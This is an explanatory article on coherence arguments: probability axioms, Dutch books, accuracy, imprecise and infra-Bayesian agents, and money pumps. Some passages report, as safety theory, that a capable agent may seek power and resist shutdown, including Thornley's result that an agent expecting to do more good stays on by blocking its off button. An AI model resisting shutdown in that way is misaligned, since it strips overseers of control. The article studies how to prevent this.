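# Whether capable AI agents should be expected to hold probabilistically coherent beliefs and preferences

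## What coherence means and what is being predicted

Coherence is the internal consistency of an agent's beliefs and preferences. Coherent beliefs obey the axioms of probability, and coherent preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program that browses the web and writes code to finish a task.

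Philosophers and statisticians developed the theory mainly to work out how people ought to reason and choose, and economists have often used it to describe how people do choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. Some AI safety researchers use it to predict that sufficiently capable AI agents will end up coherent, or nearly so. They argue that incoherence wastes resources and that either training or the agents themselves will remove the waste. Critics question the mathematics behind the prediction, argue that coherence would take too much computing power, or doubt that the prediction applies to the AI systems that companies actually build.

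### Beliefs

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms for credences. First, no credence is below 0. Second, the credence that at least one of all the possibilities is true is 1. Third, if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to a dry day, 0.3 to light rain and 0.2 to heavy rain must therefore give 0.5 to rain of either kind. If she gives it 0.6, her credences are incoherent, even though each looks reasonable alone, and a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by combining bets at her odds.

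Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule for learning. When an agent receives evidence, it sets its credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to 0, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. The encyclopedia's example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested whether the Sun bends starlight, as Einstein's theory of general relativity entails. The calculation below uses invented starting credences.

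| Possibility | Credence before the eclipse | Credence after seeing the light bend |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true, light bends | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Theory false, light bends | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Theory false, light does not bend | 0.5 | 0 |

With H for the theory, E for the evidence and Cr for credence, the new credence in H is Cr(H and E) / Cr(E) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, since Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E) = 1 × 0.2 / 0.5. More surprising evidence changes credences more. If the astronomer had begun with 0.05 in the middle row and 0.75 in the last, the same observation would have raised the credence in the theory from 0.2 to 0.8.

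The table also illustrates coherence over time. Before the eclipse, the astronomer sees a 0.5 chance that their credence in the theory will become 0.4 and a 0.5 chance that it will become 0. The average is 0.2, which is their present credence. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) use this match to define coherence for machine-learning models. A model's current predictions must agree with the average of its possible predictions after an update, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Most such models do not update by exact conditionalization, so the match can fail. A researcher can check it using only the model's predictions and updates.

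A coherent agent can still be wrong about the world. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster gives credence 1 to every claim that is true in that absurd outcome and 0 to every other claim. These credences obey the probability axioms, so they are coherent. Learning from evidence need not help, because the result depends on the agent's starting credences. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent observer may grow more confident that the next raven will be black, while another, with different starting credences, grows less confident. Subjective Bayesians, who are one school of Bayesians, accept both responses.

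Accuracy does not guarantee coherence either, unless it is perfect. An agent with credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood would satisfy the axioms. Short of that, as Reason and colleagues point out, a model can predict accurately at every input and still update incoherently. Replacing the model's current prediction with the average of its expected later predictions repairs this incoherence, but either one could be closer to the truth.

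### Preferences

An agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable or more worthy of choice, and it is indifferent when it takes them to be equally so. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) casts doubt on this axiom with a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. A thoughtful person might neither prefer one of these options nor be indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one option, such as a third person learning to read, would make her prefer it. If the improvement leaves her as undecided as before, she has a preferential gap.

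Whether an agent can have such a gap depends partly on what "preference" means. Some economists identify preference with choice, and on that view preferences are automatically complete, since an agent that must choose always picks something. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgment that explains choice, and an agent may have made no judgment. An experiment that forces an AI system to answer "A" or "B" will therefore record a preference every time, even when the system has none.

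Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent wants an outcome. Theorists use lotteries to find these numbers. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, and ask what chance of winning Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the traveller answers three quarters, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same preferences.

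That sum was already an expected utility, which is the total of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the idea with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. An agent can trade an apple for a fair coin toss that gives it an orange on heads and a plum on tails (Yudkowsky's version gives three plums, which makes the choice easier). The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is more than the apple, so an expected utility maximiser accepts, even though tails would leave it worse off. An agent's preferences are coherent in the full sense when utilities can be assigned so that every preference favours the option with the higher expected utility.

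Expected utility theory places no limit on what an agent may want, so a coherent agent may have terrible aims. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The drone's beliefs also affect what it does. If its map marks a motorway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. The drone could satisfy every axiom while delivering the bomb or relying on the wrong map.

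### Describing an agent from the outside

An agent could be coherent because it stores probabilities, updates them by Bayes' theorem, calculates the expected utility of each course of action and takes the one with the highest. An agent may also be an as-if maximiser, whose behaviour fits that description whatever goes on inside it.

Arbital illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices then fit any price per life between those two figures. Robert may have no such price in mind, and the idea might appall him. He may have rearranged the budget until he could find no way to save anyone else. But if no single price fitted his choices, even after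 setting aside options too large for the remaining budget, he could save more people by moving money between uses.

Most of the theorems in this debate are about agents that behave as if they maximise a utility function, so finding nothing resembling a utility function inside an AI system would not refute them. Coherent behaviour also does not reveal a unique set of beliefs and goals, since, as Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many pairings of a world-model with a goal.

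The same caution applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the subject of most recent experiments. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. It takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the values to lower the network's average surprisal on human writing. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 for a token given a probability of 0.5, and about 2.3 for one given 0.1. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. They also improve its mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers with a numerical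 score. Many developers now also give the model tools so that it can act as an agent.

A model's next-token probabilities sum to 1 by construction, but they are probabilities about text. To measure the probability a model assigns to an event such as rain, researchers usually ask it for a number. In their main experiment, Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question in a separate session, so that it could not see its earlier answers and make the new one match. They warn that such a test measures the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense.

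### Three strengths of the prediction

The claim that capable agents will be coherent can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave another untouched.

Exact coherence, the most demanding version, would require a capable agent's credences and preferences to satisfy every axiom. Since the probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, the agent would have to recognise every theorem of logic, however long the proof. Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, and Yudkowsky, among the best-known defenders of the forecast, agrees that real agents lack the resources for perfect coherence. Exact coherence is therefore weak as a literal forecast, but theorists still use it as an idealisation, working out what an exactly coherent agent would do and hoping that real agents come close.

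In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky claims that such agents will appear coherent to humans. Humans will be unable to "specifically predict in advance any large coherence violation", he argues, because the agent, or the process that produced it, can find and remove any flaw that humans can foresee. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in a theorem that nobody has proved is not exactly coherent, but it appears coherent because no human can point to the error or safely bet against it. An agent that pays for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, another to San Jose and a third back to Berkeley, because it prefers each destination to the city it is leaving, is neither exactly nor apparently coherent.

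The claim that "sufficiently optimized" agents appear coherent is hard to test. It allows for small lapses that someone notices afterwards, so only a large and predictable lapse would count against it. Even then, a defender can always reply that the agent was not sufficiently optimized. The claim has content only if there is a measure of optimisation that does not depend on coherence.

The most modest version is coherence pressure. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace argues that agents with preferences have some incentive to become more coherent, since incoherence can make them lose things they value. She adds that the incentive may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". This claim is about the direction of change, so it could be true of agents that never become coherent. Relevant evidence would show whether systems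 become more coherent as training and capability increase, and whether the possibility of loss drives the change. Exact coherence would guarantee apparent coherence, but coherence pressure guarantees neither, because other pressures, including the pressure to save computation, may be stronger.

Much of the theory of AI risk depends on at least one of these claims. A familiar argument is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gain power, because both are useful for nearly any other goal. This reasoning applies to an agent whose actions consistently serve its goals, and the usual model of such an agent is an expected utility maximiser.

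Proposals for making AI safe also depend on the answer, and some need opposite answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. They would train it to approximate the credences obtained by conditionalizing on a fixed body of data, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. The system would also serve as a guardrail, withholding an output when the predicted risk of harm, compared with the risk of giving no answer, exceeds a threshold. Such a guardrail needs coherent probabilities, because if the predictor put the risk of a plan at 1% under one description and at 20% under an equivalent one, the decision could depend on the wording. Bengio and colleagues accept that a single pass through a neural network may give incoherent answers, and they add a component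 that proposes intermediate arguments for the predictor to assess and average over.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to train agents that violate the completeness axiom so that they don't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his earlier result that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do more good by staying switched on will prevent humans from pressing its off button. To avoid this, Thornley proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that agents be trained to have preferences only between outcomes in which they are shut down after the same length of time. Suppose such an agent prefers earning $2 to earning $1 before a shutdown after one hour, and has no preference between either of these and earning $3 before a shutdown after two hours. It can't be indifferent in both comparisons with the $3, because then it would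 also have to be indifferent between the $1 and the $2. At least one of those comparisons must therefore be a preferential gap, a lack of preference that isn't indifference, which completeness rules out.

If capable agents become exactly coherent, agents of Thornley's kind cannot last. If there is only a pressure towards coherence, developers might be able to train against it. If capable agents only appear coherent, whether Thornley's kind can last depends on whether an outsider could exploit their remaining incoherence to make them lose something they value.

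## Proofs that incoherent beliefs guarantee losses

The best-known argument for coherent beliefs is that incoherent ones expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this argument in passing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

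Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. At those credences, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she spends $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

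De Finetti treated a credence as a price at which the agent will either buy or sell a bet. He proved that if an agent's prices violate the probability axioms, someone trading at those prices can assemble a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the proof one axiom at a time.

If an agent's credence in a claim is below 0, say −0.1, she will pay a bookmaker 10 cents to take a ticket on which she may later owe $1. If her credence in something certain is only 0.9, the bookmaker buys a ticket on it from her for 90 cents and collects $1. The forecaster described earlier violates the addition axiom by giving 0.3 to light rain, 0.2 to heavy rain and 0.6 to rain of either kind. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on rain of either kind for 60 cents and buys separate tickets on light rain and heavy rain from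 her for a total of 50 cents. If it rains, she collects $1 and pays out $1, and if it stays dry, no ticket pays out, so she loses 10 cents either way. If her credence in rain of either kind had been too low instead, the bookmaker would have made the same trades in the opposite direction.

John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book from a finite set of bets against an agent whose prices obey the axioms. At coherent prices each bet has an expected value of zero, so any bundle of them does too. A bundle that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such bundle exists. The argument needs this theorem because if coherent agents were just as vulnerable, the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to be coherent.

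The largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee, per dollar of total stake, equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single credence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result. Ana would have to move each of her credences by 0.1 to reach 0.5 and 0.5, so she loses 10 cents per dollar on two one-dollar tickets. If an agent is only slightly incoherent, a bookmaker can guarantee only a small loss on each dollar it stakes. Andrews and Sarkar used this quantity to compute Dutch books against language models.

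### Accuracy in place of money

A believer may not care about money, so in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce replaced the bets with a measure of accuracy. The simplest such measure is squared error. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the credences, so lower is better. If it rains, Ana scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and she scores 0.52 again. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 either way, so Ana could have been more accurate whatever the weather.

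Plotting Ana's credences as the point (0.6, 0.6) shows why. The perfectly accurate point is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between those two. The nearest of them to Ana's point is (0.5, 0.5), whose squared distance from either end of the line is 0.50. The step from Ana's point to (0.5, 0.5) meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem her squared distance from either end is 0.50 plus the step's squared length of 0.02, or 0.52.

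Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result for any finite list of claims. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible case, and for any coherent forecast, no other forecast scores at least as well in every case. Their proof covers every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning a rule under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting her real credence. Squared error is proper. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

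The result depends on that choice of rule. Under absolute error, Ana scores 1.0 whether or not it rains, and so does someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences about rain and no rain beats any other in both cases, because each pair's two possible scores add up to 2. The accuracy argument therefore replaces an assumption about betting with an assumption about what counts as accuracy. The second assumption holds for some real systems, such as language models, which developers train using surprisal, a proper score. The theorem guarantees that a better forecast exists, but not that training will find it.

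The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) includes an objection from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson that matters for real agents. They imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. She has a credence of 0.7 in heads and, incoherently, 0.6 in tails. If she lowers only her credence in tails, she scores better if the coin lands heads but worse if it lands tails. To be sure of improving, she must also change her credence in heads, the only one her evidence supported. An agent that uses the theorem to guarantee an improvement may therefore move away from its evidence.

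The other objection concerns beliefs that affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader will make a claim true if your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation. If you hold any other credences, he will make the claim false when your credence in it is above 0.5, and true otherwise. The incoherent pair gives a squared error of 0.05, and any other pair gives at least 0.25. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew reply by limiting the principle behind the argument to cases in which the agent's beliefs don't influence what they are about. The limited principle doesn't apply to a forecaster whose predictions move a market.

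### Learning, and what an agent should expect to believe

Neither argument so far covers how beliefs should change. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument that does, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It constructs bets that guarantee a loss for an agent who plans to respond to evidence in some way other than conditionalization.

In the eclipse example, the astronomer began with a credence of 0.2 in the theory and 0.5 in the light bending. When the light bent, conditionalization raised her credence in the theory to 0.4. Suppose instead that she plans to raise it only to 0.3. Before the eclipse, a bookmaker who knows her plan sells her two tickets at prices she considers fair. One costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the theory is true. The other costs 15 cents and pays 30 cents if the light doesn't bend.

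| What happens | Paid for tickets | Received | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bends; she sells the first ticket back at her new price | 35 cents | 30 cents | −5 cents |
| Light does not bend; the first ticket is worthless and the second pays | 35 cents | 30 cents | −5 cents |

In Lewis's general version, which needs one more ticket, the loss is the gap between the agent's conditional credence and its planned credence, multiplied by its credence in the evidence. In this example, the loss is (0.4 − 0.3) × 0.5, or 5 cents. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from such a strategy.

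Both results hold only under certain conditions. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can choose the right tickets only if the agent has settled on her deviant response in advance, so he cannot plan against an agent who follows no fixed rule. The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive. Dmitri Gallow has shown that if they overlap, even an agent who conditionalizes can lose for certain. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued from accuracy instead that an agent who scores her beliefs with a proper scoring rule, and who knows what she might learn, expects to score best by planning to conditionalize.

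The astronomer's plan also violates the martingale property, which requires her present credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by their probability. She expects to end up at 0.3 or 0 with equal chances, for an average of 0.15, but her present credence is 0.2. If she expected further evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Pettigrew has also proved that if an agent's present credences are not a weighted average of the credences she might come to have, some other combination of present and future credences has a better total accuracy score in every case.

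Still, sensible agents sometimes violate the martingale property. William Talbott's example is a woman who is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten the dinner, so her credence will then be 0.1. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti for 99 cents now, and buy it back for 10 cents next year. She could protect herself by lowering her credence to 0.1 today, but she would be discarding something she knows. Keeping a diary or refusing to sell would be better. The property is a reasonable requirement for agents that only gain information, but a poor one for agents that delete old memories or expect someone else to alter their beliefs.

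### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox derived the probability axioms in 1946 without using bets or scores. He assumed that an agent represents the plausibility of each claim, given what it knows, by a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of a claim determines the plausibility of its negation, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true. The agent must also reach the same answer by any valid route, so "A and B" must be as plausible as "B and A". Given some further conditions on how smoothly these numbers vary, and a rich enough stock of claims, the numbers must be probabilities or a simple rescaling of them, such as odds of 3 to 1 in place of a credence of 0.75. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern later showed that the result can fail without a rich enough stock of claims, by finding a counterexample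 with a finite number of them.

Cox's theorem adds a reason to expect agents to reason with probabilities that has nothing to do with exploitation. Anyone who builds a reasoner that assigns one number to each claim and combines the numbers by consistent rules will have built a probabilistic reasoner, perhaps without intending to. Arbital groups the theorem with results about agents that defeat their own aims, but Cox's proof doesn't show that an agent loses anything by breaking his assumptions. Critics of sharp probabilities also reject the first assumption, that each claim gets a single number.

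### From the theorems to a forecast about agents

De Finetti's theorem is about prices, so using it to predict what agents will do requires assuming that they treat their credences as prices. Ana might instead weight the first ticket's possible gain and loss by her credences. She gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't, so the total is 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, and she refuses. Reasoning this way, she would pay at most 50 cents for either ticket, just as a coherent person with credences of 0.5 would, so the bookmaker's trap fails.

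De Finetti's rule gives a different answer because it uses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in place of Ana's actual credence in no rain. Brian Hedden has drawn attention to this step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it presupposes a significant part of the conclusion. Arbital's example has the same weakness. A trader offers someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails 0.8 of an apple on either result, in exchange for one apple now. By her credences, the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and loses a fifth of an apple. But if she values the apple in her hand by the same method, as an apple if heads and an apple if tails, it is worth 1.3 apples, and she keeps it. Incoherent credences produce a loss only when they are used in certain ways, and an agent who has them can still behave coherently.

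An agent loses money this way only if someone offers it the bets, and a foolish bookmaker would make it richer instead. If Ana sells both her tickets for a total of $1.20, she will owe exactly $1 and keep 20 cents. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". He also showed how to restate the original argument so that these sure gains don't cancel out the sure losses, by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. That helps with the question of what is rational, but an agent's actual losses still depend on who offers it bets. A trading program has rivals searching all day for inconsistent prices, but a program that schedules deliveries may never meet such a rival.

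Agents can also decline bets. After buying the first ticket, Ana can notice that buying the second would guarantee a loss, and stop. A person may also have good reason to refuse two bets together even if each is acceptable separately. The encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. He might risk $2 on either bet, but not $4 on both.

Avoiding a Dutch book on a logical or mathematical claim can require worse judgment. Suppose an agent must set a price at which it will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true. The statement is either provable or refutable, but the agent has no idea which. At 50 cents, the agent is certain to lose to someone who knows the answer and can choose whether to buy or sell. Only a price of $0 or $1 gives it a chance of avoiding a loss, though its evidence supports neither. Checking large sets of beliefs for coherence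 also takes a lot of computation.

Many defenders of the argument accept most of this. On a reading that Skyrms traces to Ramsey, the bookmaker only dramatizes the real fault, which is that an incoherent agent evaluates the same prospects differently depending on how they are presented. This reading strengthens the argument as a criticism of incoherent beliefs, at least for agents whose credences guide their choices in the usual way, but it weakens the forecast that capable agents will be coherent. If the fault need not cause losses, training and competition may do nothing to correct it.

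### Agents without a single probability

An agent can also avoid Dutch books without having one exact credence in each claim. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of imprecise probabilities, in which a set of probability functions represents an agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The members might all give heads a probability of 0.5 if a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but between them give every value from 0 to 1 if the coin's bias is unknown.

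On Walley's approach, the agent buys a ticket only at or below the lowest value in its range and sells only at or above the highest. At prices in between, it may do neither. Suppose an agent's range is 0.4 to 0.6 for rain and the same for no rain. It pays at most 40 cents for each ticket, so it spends at most 80 cents on a pair that pays out $1. Walley proved that a set of ranges avoids sure loss exactly when at least one coherent set of credences fits inside all of them. In this example, credences of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain fit. Ranges of 0.55 to 0.65 for both claims would fail, because the agent would pay $1.10 for the same pair.

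The main Bayesian reply is that an agent with a range of credences can miss a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both gains $5 for certain. An agent with one exact credence accepts A if the credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. An agent whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.8 may regard each bet as optional and refuse both, which is a dominated strategy. It could avoid this by betting as if its credence were the midpoint, 0.45, but Elga argues that the range would then serve no purpose.

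Elga's argument was too strong as he first stated it. The philosopher Chandler showed that at least one version of the imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. Chandler and, separately, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found that an imprecise decision rule can require an agent to accept at least one of the two bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this rule gives strange advice in other cases, and that an imprecise agent may legitimately refuse both bets.

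Imprecise agents also have trouble learning. If an agent's range for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 1, evidence that favours one side without settling the matter leaves the range unchanged. Other evidence can widen a range that began as a single number. In Roger White's example, someone takes a claim about which you know nothing and writes either the claim or its negation, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He has painted the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and he tosses it. Your credence in heads starts at exactly 0.5, but it spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1 once you see which sentence landed face up, whichever one it is. Each member of the committee satisfies the martingale property, but the agent knew in advance that it would lose its precise credence.

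Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, applies related ideas to learning agents. A Bayesian learner usually needs the truth, or something close to it, to be among its hypotheses, but no agent can hold a complete model of a world more complicated than itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the others. The agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. When it learns something, it keeps a record of the utility it expected in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

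Such an agent handles Elga's bets well. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, taking A alone has a worst-case expected value of −$5, taking B alone −$7.50, refusing both $0, and taking both $5, so it takes both. An agent with an exact credence between 0.4 and 0.6 would do the same, so a Bayesian can answer that the set of distributions has made no difference to the agent's behavior, which is true for this one problem. But if the same agent is offered only one of the bets, it refuses, whereas an exact agent would refuse A with a credence above 0.6 and B with a credence below 0.4. No single credence explains both refusals, yet in neither case has the agent accepted a certain loss or turned down a certain gain.

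## Whether incoherent preferences must lead to losing trades

Dutch book arguments constrain only an agent's credences. The matching argument about preferences has two parts. The first is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which identifies exactly which preferences fit a utility function. The second is a collection of money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent's preferences permit but that leave it worse off by its own standards.

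### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
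| Transitivity | Its comparisons line up in an order | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference as it was | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs every probability | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q between 0 and 1 |

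An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof uses the method that gave a trip to Bangkok its utility of 3/4 earlier. The method works for every outcome because continuity guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Completeness and transitivity then let us rank lotteries by their chance of the best outcome.

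Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are on a roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. His agent chooses between acts whose results depend on the state of the world, without being told how likely each state is. If its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, which include a close relative of independence, they determine a single set of credences and a utility function. For example, an agent that would rather win $100 if it rains than on a fair coin toss must have a credence above 0.5 in rain.

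Neither theorem is about losses. Each axiom requires a separate argument to show that an agent that violates it will lose something.

### Paying to go in a circle

The taxi passenger described earlier prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Suppose she will pay $50 for each ride to a city she prefers. She starts in Berkeley, takes three taxis, and ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less. No utility function fits her preferences, because each city in the circle would need a higher number than the one before it. Arbital credits the example to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

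A little foresight would protect her. If she knows that all three rides are on offer, she can see that from San Jose she would pay to return to Berkeley. Taking the second ride would therefore leave her back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. She would rather stay in San Francisco, so she pays only $50, for one ride that she wanted.

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In the taxi example, a driver meets the passenger in Berkeley and offers to go away for $50. If she refuses, he will offer her a free ride to San Jose, and if she refuses that, a free ride to San Francisco. Working backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers San Francisco to Berkeley. Turning down San Jose would therefore take her to San Francisco, and she prefers San Jose, so she would accept that ride. Refusing to pay would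 then take her to San Jose, and she would rather be in Berkeley with $50 less. So she pays the $50, although she could have stayed in Berkeley for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson adds more rounds to raise the loss to over a million dollars.

Independence is the axiom that ordinary people most famously violate. Arbital adapts a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

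| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. The first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. An expected utility maximiser would take B both times if the extra $4 million were worth more than a ninth as much to it as the first million, and A both times if the extra money were worth less than that.

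The second choice is the first choice preceded by a coin toss that may end the game with nothing, and the money pump exploits this. A switch starts at A, and someone is about to toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails she gets whichever option from the first choice the switch shows. Before the toss she effectively faces the second choice, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she has lost two cents on tails and one cent on heads.

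She too could look ahead, see that she would move the switch back, and keep her first penny. In Gustafsson's version, the switch starts at B, and she may move it to A for free if the coin lands tails. She wants the 45% chance of $5 million, but she knows that after tails she will move the switch and give up that chance. So she pays a penny now to lock the switch at B, though she could have had the same gamble for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

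Gustafsson builds a related money pump against a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to a $100 bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference. The infra-Bayesian rule of choosing the option with the best worst case produces this pattern, so the pump also matters for agents without exact credences.

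### Sticking to a plan

All of Gustafsson's pumps rely on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has already passed up. The philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute agent rejects this principle. It picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would otherwise choose differently. A resolute player in the Allais game plans to leave the switch at B, leaves it there after tails, and never needs to buy a lock. Sami Petersen (2023) notes in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of this idea as "updatelessness". The infra-Bayesian agents of the previous section also keep to their original plan.

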